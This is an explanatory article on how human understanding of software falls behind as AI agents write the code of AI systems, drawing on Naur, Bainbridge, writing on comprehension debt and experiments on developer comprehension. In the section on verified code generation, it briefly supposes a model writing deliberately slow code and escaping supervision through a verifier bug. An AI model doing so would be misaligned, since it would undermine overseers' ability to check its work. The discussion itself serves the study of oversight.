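# Loss of Human Understanding as AI Designs AI

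## What it means to understand a system that AI helped to build

Loss of human understanding is the risk that AI systems, and the code and research behind them, develop beyond what anyone can explain, predict or safely change. The worry is older than AI, because engineers have long inherited software they could not follow. It has grown because AI companies now use their own models to build the next ones. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026.

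A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It is usually a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Besides the network itself, engineers maintain a large codebase that collects and filters data, spreads training over thousands of chips and delivers the finished model to users. They also choose the data and the training recipe, which sets such things as the size of the network, the order of the training data and the behaviour that later training rewards. They run many smaller experiments to inform the recipe, and they test the model for safety before release.

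AI systems now contribute to all of this, mostly as coding agents. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) defines a coding agent as a language model with tools for reading and writing files and running programs. It can work through many steps without a person approving each one. Researchers at OpenAI have agents write code and run experiments, and in September 2026 the company announced that it had an "automated research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Models also write some of the data used to train later models, and they grade answers in safety tests.

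Understanding a system that AI helped to build means being able to explain why it works as it does, predict what it will do, and change it safely. These abilities usually go together, but an operator who has watched a program for years may predict its behaviour well without knowing the cause. A developer may repeat a correct explanation from the manual and still break something with the first edit. Understanding also depends on the task. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, judge comprehension relative to what the developer is trying to do. Someone can know a billing program well enough to correct a tax rate but not nearly well enough to move the program to a new database.

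### Naur's view of a program as a theory

The standard reference on what programmers know is *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), a lecture by the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur. He argued that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' minds of how the program handles some part of the world's affairs, and that the source code and documents are a secondary record of that theory. Naur used "theory" in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense, in which a person who has a theory can do a thing well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

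Naur named three areas in which this knowledge goes beyond anything written down. The programmer can explain which part of the world each part of the program corresponds to, and what the program rightly leaves out. The programmer can justify why each part is the way it is, including the judgments that rest on intuition. And when someone asks for a new feature, the programmer can see which existing features it resembles, and therefore where the change belongs.

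His best evidence is a story about a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a machine. Group A had written one that worked very well. Group B set out to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer, and received the annotated source code, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from group A. In several major cases, group B proposed patches that made no use of facilities already in the compiler's structure, although the documentation discussed those facilities at length. These patches would have wrecked the design's simplicity. Each time, group A spotted the problem at once and suggested a simple solution within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without help from group A. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made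 it useless.

Naur's other case was a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked with it since the design stage. They relied on their own knowledge and the annotated code, and could not think of any other documentation that would help. The programmers who ran individual installations had full documentation but regularly got stuck on problems that the first group easily solved.

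Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the program keeps running and producing useful results. The death becomes visible only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can make it intelligently. Naur called it "strictly impossible" to re-establish the theory from documents alone, though he allowed that new teams rarely start with no knowledge of the old theory. He thought they would usually do better to discard the program text and solve the problem afresh.

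Naur's two cases, which he had either lived through or heard about from participants, show that good documentation can fail to convey a design to competent and motivated people. They do not prove that it must always fail. For that stronger claim, Naur argued that nobody can reduce the relevant similarities to rules, just as nobody can write down the criteria by which they recognise a face. But neural networks now recognise faces without anyone having written the criteria, so the absence of stateable rules does not prove that only a person can hold the theory of a program.

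People disagree about whether a coding agent can hold a theory in Naur's sense. A language model's parameters do not change while people use it, and it keeps no memory from one conversation to the next, so an agent begins each session with whatever it can read. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) concludes, against Naur, that the theory must reside outside the mind, mainly in the code, where people can inspect it, run it and check it. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) makes a similar case for well-composed natural language. But an agent's need for a complete written record does not make the record complete, and group B lacked the theory even though it had the record. The software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey takes a middle position in *Cognitive Debt Revisited* (2026), arguing that the theory is spread across people, documents, tests, conversations, tools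 and, increasingly, AI agents.

### Verification and understanding

Group B's patches might well have passed every test of the compiler's output. Naur pointed out that programmers can usually make a given change in many ways, all of them correct if judged only by what the program then does. People can verify that a result is correct without understanding why it is correct.

*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) quotes a developer whose team could not understand the code. When a bug appeared, they gave it to an AI system to analyse and fix, then ran regression tests, which check that whatever worked before still works. The repair may be good, but the team understands the code no better than it did before the bug.

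How far that matters depends on what the tests cover. In *Comprehension Debt*, the engineer Addy Osmani (2026) observes that nobody can write a test for behaviour that nobody thought to specify. For example, nobody would think to specify that an item on a screen should not turn completely transparent when the user drags it. Someone who understands the drawing code has some chance of foreseeing this problem. Tests remain necessary, though, because people who know a program intimately still make mistakes in it.

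### Code, reasons, findings and the network

An AI developer has four different things to understand. The first is the code. An engineer can see, for example, that a line of training code makes each adjustment to the network smaller from a certain point in the run. The second is the reason for that design choice, including why the team picked that point and what it tried and rejected. The third is the research finding that ideally supports the choice, from experiments in which models trained this way came out better. Somebody ought to know the conditions of those experiments before reusing the method on a larger model. The fourth is the computation by which the trained network turns a question into an answer.

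Understanding a system's code, knowing the reasons for a design decision, and knowing whether the experiment behind it was sound are separate, and one does not supply the others. Storey notes in *The Missing Stop Sign* (2026) that a person cannot recover discarded alternatives or the assumptions behind a decision from code, however carefully they inspect it. A correct account of the decision also does not guarantee that the experiment behind it was sound.

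Even when people wrote every line of the training code, nobody understood the inside of the network well. Training sets the network's parameters, billions of numbers that no one writes by hand, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, has explained only parts of the result. So it is fair to ask what AI-written code adds to a problem that already existed.

People used to acquire the other three kinds of knowledge, about the code, the reasons for choices and the experimental findings, by doing the work themselves. Storey's *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) argues that writing even a messy program leaves its author with at least a partial mental model of it, while a developer who accepts the same code from an AI system may never form one. This knowledge is more valuable because the network is opaque. When a model misbehaves and nobody can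 find the cause in its parameters, developers can still ask what data it saw, what its training rewarded, and what changed since the last version that behaved well. If they no longer understand the code, the reasons and the findings, they can't use the model's history to explain its behavior either.

### Comprehension debt

The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor of debt in software in 1992, when he compared shipping immature code to borrowing. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI* (2025) defines the principal of a technical debt as the work of modernising and tidying the code, and the interest as the complexity that slows maintenance until that work is done.

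Jason Gorman introduced the term "comprehension debt" in a blog post of 30 September 2025, according to *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026). By his definition, the debt arises when "teams produce code faster than they can understand it" (quoted in *Comprehension Debt*, jduncan, 2025). Osmani's definition, which is the easiest to apply, is the gap between how much code exists in a system and how much of it any human understands. The idea extends readily to designs and research findings.

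*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the gap between the understanding people have and the understanding their present or future work requires. Osmani would count a thousand unread lines in an abandoned prototype as debt, but Tavantzis and colleagues would not. Both measures are useful, but the amount of code people don't understand is a poor guide to the harm. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) similarly argues that heavy use of AI need not produce much debt if people test, explain and maintain what they get, while a single opaque component in a critical place can produce a great deal.

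There is also disagreement over whether people notice the debt. Osmani thinks it mostly builds up without anyone deciding to take it on, through hundreds of reviews in which the code looked fine and the tests passed. The teams in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* knew they did not understand their code, but put off dealing with this because the code worked. Presumably both happen. In either case, as Ahmad points out, automated tests and code-analysis tools cannot detect the debt, because it is a gap in the developers' knowledge.

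Storey, a professor at the University of Victoria in Canada, distinguishes three kinds of problem. One is technical debt, which is a fault in the code. For example, if a team copies the same tax calculation into nine files, it has to make nine edits when the law changes. Another is cognitive debt, the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its system. Storey's example is a student team in an entrepreneurship course. By about the eighth week, the team found that simple changes kept breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey questioned them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts should fit together.

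Intent debt is the lack of any record of the goals, constraints and reasons behind a system. A young company can have a lot of it without trouble because everyone remembers why they built things as they did. Storey compares such a company to a crossroads in rural Ireland with no stop sign, where the locals know who goes first and problems start only when a driver arrives from out of town. Each new session of a coding agent is like that driver because it starts without the team's shared memory. Storey also warns, in *Three Threats to Meaning* (2026), that too many documents can make a system harder to interpret.

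The student team is one team, as its teacher remembers it, and it had failed to write down its reasons as well, so the case does not separate cognitive debt from intent debt very cleanly. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *How Generative and Agentic AI Shift Concern from Technical Debt*, gives a purer example. Willison had AI add whole features to some projects without reviewing how it built them. This worked surprisingly well, but he lost his mental model of what the projects could do, and with it the ability to decide confidently what to do next. (Some psychologists and educators use "cognitive debt" for something else, a decline in an individual's own mental engagement or skill.)

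### No one ever understood all of it

A fair comparison with software built before AI should not assume that anyone understood the whole of a large system. Storey cites a 1988 field study by Curtis, Krasner and Iscoe, which found that large software projects depended on understanding spread over many people. Developers have long built on libraries they never read and copied solutions from the web that they only half understood. Haldar, in *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, goes further and treats this as normal in engineering. Engineers need to understand the layer that matters for the decision at hand, and to be able to say how a part behaves without continuing to think about its insides, as programmers do with the output of a compiler.

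No one person has to understand everything about a system. Tavantzis and colleagues say that a team member's ignorance is not a problem as long as the team can reach someone who knows, but becomes one when nobody does. A team therefore needs to know who knows what. Storey lists the loss of that knowledge among the signs of cognitive debt, and suggests that it happens as people take their questions to an AI system instead of a colleague.

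Several of Storey's readers objected that all this describes poor engineering. They argued that clear specifications, rigorous reviews, thorough tests and an explicit record of the architecture should prevent the loss of understanding, with or without AI. Storey agreed in principle, but answered that AI makes new structure so easy to add that a system can change faster than a team can settle on a shared understanding of it, so even disciplined teams must deliberately hold back. Her argument depends on how quickly people can absorb what agents write.

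## Why understanding could fall behind production

Understanding could fall behind production partly because, as Storey argues, people learn about a program by writing it. For example, a developer who writes a function has to decide what it should do with an empty input, while one who gets the function from an agent does not. *Theory of Developer Momentum* (2026) describes creating code and understanding it as "no longer naturally coupled".

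Reading code can make up for some of the lost understanding. In code review, a second developer reads a change before it joins the shared codebase. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski et al., 2018) reports an interview with one of Google's first employees, who said the company introduced review mainly to make people write code that others could understand. Review also meant that more than one person knew each piece of code.

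A finished code change shows the reader only the solution, without the problems that led to it. In *Do You Remember This Source Code?* (2018), Krüger, Wiemann and colleagues asked 60 open-source developers how well they knew a file they had worked on. Familiarity rose with the number of days on which they had changed the file (a rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 is a perfect match) and with the share of its lines they had written (0.55). It had almost no relation to how closely they said they tracked other people's changes to the file (0.04). This fits the idea that people learn more from writing code than from reading it, although the developers rated themselves, and some who said they tracked changes may only have glanced at notifications.

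In *Epistemological Debt*, Ginac (2026) distinguishes two ways a team can lose its understanding of a system. Newcomers hand work to agents before they have formed any theory of the system. Experienced developers have a theory, but it goes out of date as agents change the program. Ginac illustrates the second with an invented example of an engineer who designed the retry logic of a payment service. Over six months, she reviews and approves AI-generated changes that rework this logic, and every test passes. Then customers start seeing duplicate charges. Relying on her outdated theory, she first examines the check she designed to catch duplicates, but it works correctly. The fault comes from one of the changes she approved, which moved the step that creates a payment's identifying key, so each retry gets a new key and looks like a new payment.

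Inattention could produce the same mistake. Ginac proposes to separate the two explanations by having the engineer diagnose faults without AI, both in code she worked out herself and in code that changed without her. She would then be told to check carefully. If she now does as well on the second kind of code as on the first, she was only inattentive. Nobody has run this study. Controlled experiments have found that developers who used AI while learning something new understood less, which supports the account of newcomers but not yet that of experienced staff.

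### How fast people read code

Agents have sped up writing code far more than reading it. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed two sets of 371 and 246 programs from a training method in which developers review their own work. Developers who reviewed 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects in their code. A vendor's case study published by CMCrossroads puts the upper limit for review at 400 to 500 lines an hour, and suggests that anyone reviewing more than 1,000 probably isn't looking at the code at all.

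A rate of 200 lines an hour probably overestimates how fast people can understand code. It is a speed for finding defects, and learning a design well enough to change it may take longer. People also tend to read other people's code more slowly than their own.

In 2016, according to Sadowski and colleagues, Google's developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week on review, and the median change was only 24 lines long. If output per developer rose eightfold, roughly the increase Anthropic has reported for its own engineers, and review time rose in proportion, developers would spend almost 26 hours a week on review. A developer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* described weeks with 10,000 or 20,000 lines of new code, which would take 50 to 100 hours to read at 200 lines an hour.

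Reviewers can save time by checking only the purpose and overall structure of a change. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) argue that this adds to comprehension debt even when the reviewer pays full attention, because nobody learns how the code works. They also point out that a reviewer of agent-written code often has to reconstruct the reasons for it, because there is no human author to ask.

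### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes a similar problem for operators of automated industrial plants. Designers who think of the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can, which leaves the operator with the hardest cases. The operator must do the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, watch the machine, and take over when it fails.

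Automation also takes away the practice operators need for when something goes wrong. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. Skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent years watching a machine may be inexperienced again by the time it fails. Knowledge of the process also depends on practice, because people learn it by acting and seeing what happens, and they recall well what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

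Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good basis for deciding which of its decisions to accept. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may therefore need the greatest investment in operator training.

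Parts of the analogy with chemical plants are weaker for software. Plant operators may have only minutes to react, while a developer can usually stop, reread the code and run it again. Bainbridge herself noted that people are impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. The argument about loss of practice applies better to software, because it doesn't depend on time pressure.

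Ginac thinks software is worse off than the plants in one respect. Skilled plant operators were still working while their successors trained, so they had time to pass on their skills. With coding agents, experienced developers stop working out changes for themselves at the same time as newcomers do, so the knowledge of the people who should be teaching is going out of date.

### From less understanding to more delegation

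A developer who doesn't understand a piece of code will be slow to repair it by hand, and so has more reason to give the next repair to an agent. The teams in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* that handed bugs back to AI became more dependent on it in this way. A commentary published by O'Reilly adds that people need to know a program's structure to describe what they want and to steer an agent away from a bad design.

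Review can deteriorate in the same way. Agarwal and colleagues built a causal theory from a sample of 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads. In their theory, reviewers with a heavier load read less closely, so they learn less about the code, get less practice at judging it, and do worse on their next reviews. Developers surveyed and interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) also described burden leading to fatigue, missed problems and debt.

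These are developers' opinions about causes, and Agarwal and colleagues offer their theory as a set of hypotheses to test. Their data from public projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, also give some reason for hope. The share of agent-written changes that teams accepted with no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to near the rate for human-written changes, about 14%, by early 2026. Teams can evidently resume reviewing agents' changes, though the data don't measure how careful those reviews are.

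### An illustrative model

A simple model illustrates how these rates interact. It is not a forecast, and all its numbers except the reading speed are invented.

Let S be the total lines of code in a system and U the lines that at least one person on the team understands. Each week the team adds p lines, so S grows by p. People understand a share w of the new lines because they wrote them, and absorb another r lines by reading. They also lose a fraction λ of what they understood, through forgetting and staff turnover. So:

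weekly change in U = wp + r − λU

The inflow, wp + r, cannot exceed p, because the model ignores rereading of old code. If agents write everything, w is zero, and U stops growing when the lines lost each week equal the lines read, which is at U = r/λ. In a new project, U never exceeds this value, however large S becomes. If a team starts with a higher U, it falls towards this value.

Suppose a team spends ten hours a week reading code carefully, about as much as three Google developers together spent on review in 2016. At 200 lines an hour, r is 2,000 lines a week. If λ is 0.02, the ceiling is 2,000/0.02, or 100,000 lines. The table compares a team that writes 1,000 lines a week by hand, and understands every line when it writes it, with the same team after agents have raised its output eightfold. Both cases start with no code.

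| | By hand | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| New lines a week (p) | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Newly understood lines a week | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Ceiling on U | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Total code after a year (S) | 52,000 | 416,000 |
| Understood after a year (U) | about 32,000 | about 65,000 |
| Share understood | 62% | 16% |

The team with agents understands twice as much code as before, but a much smaller share of its system. Reading all 8,000 new lines each week would take 40 hours instead of ten. Reading them in ten hours would require a pace of 800 lines an hour, far above the recommended limits. The team that writes by hand can also understand only a limited amount of code, which fits the long experience that nobody understands all of a large system. But if it spent its ten hours a week rereading old code, it could keep all 52,000 lines fresh in memory through the first year.

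The result depends heavily on λ. A value of 0.02 means people lose half of what they know in about 35 weeks if nothing refreshes it. Krüger and colleagues estimated that developers who had changed a file on only one day lost half their familiarity with it in about 45 days. That gives a λ of roughly 0.11 and a ceiling under 19,000 lines. A team should forget more slowly than this, since its members return to the same code and remind one another of it. With λ at 0.02, the ceiling would double to 200,000 lines if people still wrote a quarter of the 8,000 lines themselves.

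Counting lines is the crudest part of the model. Developers can know what a large component does without knowing its lines, and agents sometimes leave duplicate code, which increases S without adding anything to understand. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) instead defines the debt as the gap between what a learner can get working with AI and what the learner can repair alone. That gap is closer to what matters but harder to measure. The model also treats every line as equally important, though understanding 16% of the lines might be plenty if they were the most important ones.

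### The comparison with compilers

Programmers stopped reading compiler output long ago, and hardly anyone thinks they should start again. Haldar places coding agents in the same series of abstractions, above compilers, software frameworks and cloud services. Each new abstraction let people forget the details below it, and each scared programmers at the time.

People can ignore a compiler's output because the programming language defines what each program means, and the compiler must preserve that meaning. The same compiler with the same settings will normally produce the same output again, so programmers can delete the output and keep the source. A request to an agent in ordinary English leaves much more for the agent to decide. If someone asks for a page where customers can cancel orders, the agent has to decide whether to allow cancellations after dispatch, and it may decide differently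 if run again. The code may then be the only record of that decision, so a team that never reads it may not know whether customers can cancel after dispatch.

Haldar concedes that most agent-written code is not yet like compiler output, because agents still make mistakes, but thinks some kinds of application have already crossed the line. Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, show what crossing it properly would involve. In their language, people write only a specification. A language model writes the program along with a proof that it meets the specification, and a separate program, the verifier, checks the proof. The specification must also leave the model no choice about the result. If q(x, o) means that output o satisfies the specification for input x, then for every permitted x:

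- some output o satisfies q(x, o)
- if q(x, o₁) and q(x, o₂) both hold, then o₁ = o₂

To specify the largest number in a list, for example, the programmer writes that the result is in the list and that no number in the list is greater, which leaves only one possible answer. Without the second condition, any number in the list would qualify, and the system would reject the specification as ambiguous. Under these rules, people almost never need to read the generated code, and anyone can regenerate it from the specification.

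The guarantee covers the program's output but not its running time, so a model could still write code that is deliberately slow on certain inputs. A bug in the verifier would leave the model unsupervised. People still have to understand the specification, since the verifier cannot detect that they asked for the wrong thing. Henniger and colleagues argue that specifications should be easier to understand than programs because they are often shorter and closer to how people think about the problem.

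Some of the code behind an AI model could work this way, such as a routine that sorts data or removes exact duplicates. But nobody can write constraints that identify the best training recipe or specify the right answer to everything a user might ask. The compiler comparison therefore applies to some of the code in AI development, but not to the reasons for design choices or the research findings behind them.

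### Specialists, explanations on demand and leverage

Knowledge has always been divided among specialists, and the model allows for that by counting a line as understood if anyone on the team understands it. More specialists would raise r, but reading capacity grows only with the number of people. A company whose developers each produce eight times as much code would need eight times the reading hours to keep up. Specialists also usually gained their expertise by building their part of the system. The engineer in Ginac's example was wrong even though she was still the person to ask about payments.

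AI systems can also explain code on request. This is the most promising reply because it could raise r directly. If explanations let people absorb code twice as fast, the ceiling in the model doubles to 200,000 lines. Keeping up with 8,000 new lines a week would take a fourfold improvement, which the theory doesn't rule out. But the explanations would have to be accurate, and people would have to remember them. Bainbridge cited research suggesting that people remember information better the more they have to process its meaning, and wondered how much an operator would learn from a display so clear that it required no thought. If explanations double both reading speed and the rate of forgetting, the ceiling doesn't change. Storey also warns that AI-written documentation can give a team the appearance of understanding and make the debt harder to detect.

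For many routine changes, people may not need to remember an explanation if they can ask for it again. This works less well when the explanation is wrong and nobody knows enough to notice, or when the person asking starts with the wrong question, as in the payment example.

Haldar accepts that understanding is falling behind but objects to treating this as simply bad. Haldar compares it to debt, which people in finance call leverage. A mortgage lets a family buy a house decades before it could pay cash. Similarly, a start-up racing to find out whether anyone wants its product should not be polishing its code, and a team might leave agent-written code unread to gain speed, provided it understands the risk. This is a good argument for prototypes, which a team may throw away before anyone has to repair them.

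The argument for taking on a debt of understanding and repaying it later is less convincing for systems that have to last. A borrower knows how much is owed and when, but Ginac argues that people running up this kind of debt usually believe they understand the system. To repay it, somebody has to form a theory of the program, which gets harder as time passes and staff leave. Storey reports the counterargument that managers have always trusted team members without understanding the details of their work. But a manager can usually find an employee who understands those details, and with unread agent-written code there may be no such person.

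Haldar also draws on Bainbridge, and places the danger in the middle of the transition, when agents are good enough to distance people from the code but not good enough to trust. On this view, better agents would solve the problem, much as reliable compilers did. That may well happen for software with clear specifications. But at a company where agents help to design their own successors, people would still need to judge when the agents had become trustworthy, while losing the practice that once made them good at judging this.

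## Experiments on how well people understand code that AI wrote for them

If people learn a program mainly by writing it, they should do worse on tests about code that an AI system wrote for them. Researchers have only recently started to check this, because there was little reason to ask whether people understood code they had written themselves. Oertel and colleagues checked a published review of 95 experiments on code comprehension and found none that tested people on code they had produced themselves.

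The existing controlled studies are small, with 15 to 54 participants each, and not all of them find a loss of understanding. They differ in what the AI could do and what the test covered, so their scores are not directly comparable.

### Finding planted errors

Oertel and colleagues made the most direct comparison. Their 35 participants included students, academic staff and professional developers, all with at least basic knowledge of Java. Each person was given three small tasks: removing a line break from the end of a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating invoices. They wrote one program by hand, wrote another with help from an AI chat, and only read the third task's description. This crossover design let the researchers compare each person's results across all three conditions. The researchers also varied which task went with which condition.

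Participants thought the study was about code quality and efficiency. Once their programs had passed a set of tests, the experimenter made four small changes, called mutations, to each one and asked the participant to find them. A mutation might change a number by one, reverse a condition or swap a plus for a minus. The altered programs were still valid Java, so participants couldn't find the mutations by looking for syntax errors. To notice that an invoice program now adds a discount instead of subtracting it, a reader has to know what the line is supposed to do or remember what it looked like before. For the third task, participants searched a ready-made solution that contained five errors.

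| | Self-written | AI-assisted | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Seconds per error found (adjusted) | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |
| Share of markings that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Participants searched their own code 20% faster than AI-assisted code and found 11% more errors, or about one extra error for every three programs. Adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the time per error was an estimated 22% lower for self-written code. The 95% confidence interval was roughly 1% to 38%, which only just excludes no difference. The gap between AI-assisted and unseen code was much larger, at 52%.

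Much of the advantage of writing the code seems to have come from remembering it. Participants said they remembered the original line for 59% of the errors they found in their own code (about 74 of 124), but for only 34% in AI-assisted code (about 38 of 112). Oertel and colleagues concede that they may partly have measured recall. But participants who rated their understanding of a program one point higher on a five-point scale needed about 20% less time per error, so the test probably measured some comprehension too. Five participants also said that the mistakes they had made while programming helped them know where to look later.

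With the AI chat, average programming time fell from 24 minutes 41 seconds to 14 minutes 31 seconds. The later search for errors took only half a minute longer, and participants missed an average of a third of an error more. For programs this small, that trade-off could be worthwhile. Participants might have done as well in the search if they had spent some of the ten minutes they saved reading the code, but the experiment did not test this. They mostly didn't do so on their own, as screen recordings showed about as much checking in both conditions, and ten participants said they had looked over the generated code only superficially.

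In an unplanned analysis of how people used the chat, Oertel and colleagues measured what share of the final program's lines also appeared in the AI's answers, and how much of the task description people had copied into their prompts. People who scored high on either measure took longer to find each error, and the combination was worse than the two effects taken separately. People who rated themselves as more proficient with language models were also slower. The analysis included only 35 people, who chose how to work, and those who pasted everything may have been less interested in the task to begin with.

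The choice of model also matters. For data protection, Oertel and colleagues ran a small open model, Qwen3-32B, on their own hardware, with its reasoning mode switched off. In ten tests on the grade calculator task, its first attempt failed every time, so participants who got that task with the chat usually had something to work out for themselves. A current frontier model would leave much less to fix. Oertel and colleagues say people might then learn less, or they might find the code easier to follow because it is closer to what they expected.

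### Learning an unfamiliar library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested what developers learn from a task, rather than how well they know the resulting program. The study recruited 52 people, most of them professional or freelance programmers and more than half with at least seven years of coding experience. None had used Trio, a library (a package of reusable code) that helps Python programs do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two short exercises with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI chat assistant that could see their code and write the full solution. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

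The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, about three-quarters of a standard deviation (p = 0.01). Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports averages of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other group, a gap of 17 percentage points, although 4.15 points out of 27 is closer to 15. The AI group was not significantly faster. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes in total writing questions, which used up the time the assistant saved them. Everyone with AI finished the second exercise, but four people in the other group did not.

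The gap was largest on questions about debugging and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the errors people encountered during the task. The median participant without AI ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group. Some were typing mistakes, but others came from misusing Trio's central ideas, and people had to understand those ideas to fix them. The AI usually gave people code that worked the first time, so they got less practice at diagnosing faults.

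Shen and Tamkin also used the screen recordings to sort the AI group into six patterns of use. Four people who had the AI write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Four others who kept asking it to check or fix their code were the slowest, at 31 minutes, and scored lowest, at 24%. Seven people who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI. The two people who had the AI generate the code and then asked it questions until they understood the code scored highest, at 86%.

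Two people are far too few to establish anything about a method, and they may simply have been more curious or more able than the rest. The same recordings show that participants who retyped the AI's code by hand scored no better than those who pasted it, so the physical act of writing does not seem to help people learn. The quiz tested general knowledge of Trio, so someone could do badly on it and still understand the few lines they had just submitted.

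### Changing an existing program

Professional developers modify existing programs more often than they start new ones. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) gave 15 graduate students a 3,818-line web application for sports data and asked them to add two features, such as a field for distances. The students added the first without AI and the second with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code and answers questions inside the editor. After adding each feature, they took a test on the application.

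With Copilot, students finished the first part of a feature in half the time, and their code passed an average of 7.2 out of 13 automated tests, up from 4.2 without it. Their comprehension scores barely changed, at 7.86 out of 15 without Copilot and 7.27 with it (p = 0.59). One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first solution but scored only 5 on comprehension.

Every student worked without Copilot first, so by the second test they had spent an hour or so with the same application. Qiao and colleagues point out that this familiarity should have raised the later score. It did not, which might mean that Copilot held back their learning or that they were tired, and the design can't separate these explanations. Ten of the 15 students said Copilot had not helped them understand the application, and one of them had used it mainly to search through the code.

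Again, the students differed widely in how they used the tool. The eight with higher comprehension scores switched from writing code to looking at code 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for the other seven. Accepting a Copilot suggestion counted as writing, so the difference was partly in whether students went back to inspect code that Copilot had produced. The lower-scoring students spent 24% of their time reading Copilot's responses, three times the share of the higher-scoring students. Stronger programmers may check their work more and also score better for unrelated reasons, so these figures do not show that checking improved comprehension.

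In *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), the 21 participants also understood about as much overall with AI as without it, according to Oertel and colleagues. But Alakmeh and colleagues divided novice programmers into three types: self-sufficient, understanding-gated and AI-steered. The AI-steered participants could complete tasks with the AI, but according to Tavantzis and colleagues they were significantly worse at explaining what they had done and applying it elsewhere. An average over all the participants can hide this kind of loss. However, people can't be randomly assigned to be AI-steered, and the same participants might have struggled without AI too.

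A related study, which *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) attributes to Anderson and colleagues, found that AI let people with a moderate understanding of a system finish a task that comparable people without AI did not finish. A finished task used to be reasonable evidence that the programmer understood the code, but it is much weaker evidence when the programmer used AI.

### A coding agent and a restricted chatbot

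All the tools so far left people at least some of the work of putting the code together, but a coding agent can edit the files itself. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned computer science students to one of two AI systems and asked them to build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a larger board. One system was an agent that edited the student's files directly and let the student accept or reject each edit. The other was a chatbot that could not see the student's code and offered only short explanations or generic snippets of up to five lines. Both used GPT-4.1, and the final analysis covered 54 students.

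A group with no AI would have been a cleaner comparison, but a ban on AI is hard to enforce. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's study, about a third of the no-AI group used AI anyway. Students could ask the restricted chatbot questions but still had to write the program themselves. The chatbot was far more limited than ordinary chat assistants, so the experiment mostly compares reviewing code with writing it.

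After finishing the game, students answered 12 questions about their own program. They could not look at the program, except for short extracts included in some of the questions.

| Type of question | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which names and elements appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
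| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

The agent users did little better than guessing when they tried to recognise their own code. The agent's programs were longer, averaging about 125 lines of JavaScript compared with 83, so its users had more to remember. The difference in recognition is the largest in any of the experiments, but it matters least because a developer can normally open the file and look. The agent users' trouble explaining what a piece of code was for is more worrying.

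Agent users were just as good, however, at predicting what a change would do. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how their website behaved without knowing its code. The questions showed the relevant extract of code, so a student with some general knowledge of web pages could often have worked out the answer from it. For example, one question asked what would happen to the page without the rule that centred it.

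The researchers then tested whether students could change their programs, giving them 20 minutes to add three features, such as a reset button, with only the restricted chatbot for help. The two groups did about equally well. Agent users started from more complete programs but understood them less. In the researchers' statistical model, the better starting point raised their scores on the new task by about 18 percentage points, and the weaker comprehension lowered them by about 20. These estimates depend on the assumption that comprehension itself caused the better results, though the model accounted for students' scores on a web programming quiz they took beforehand.

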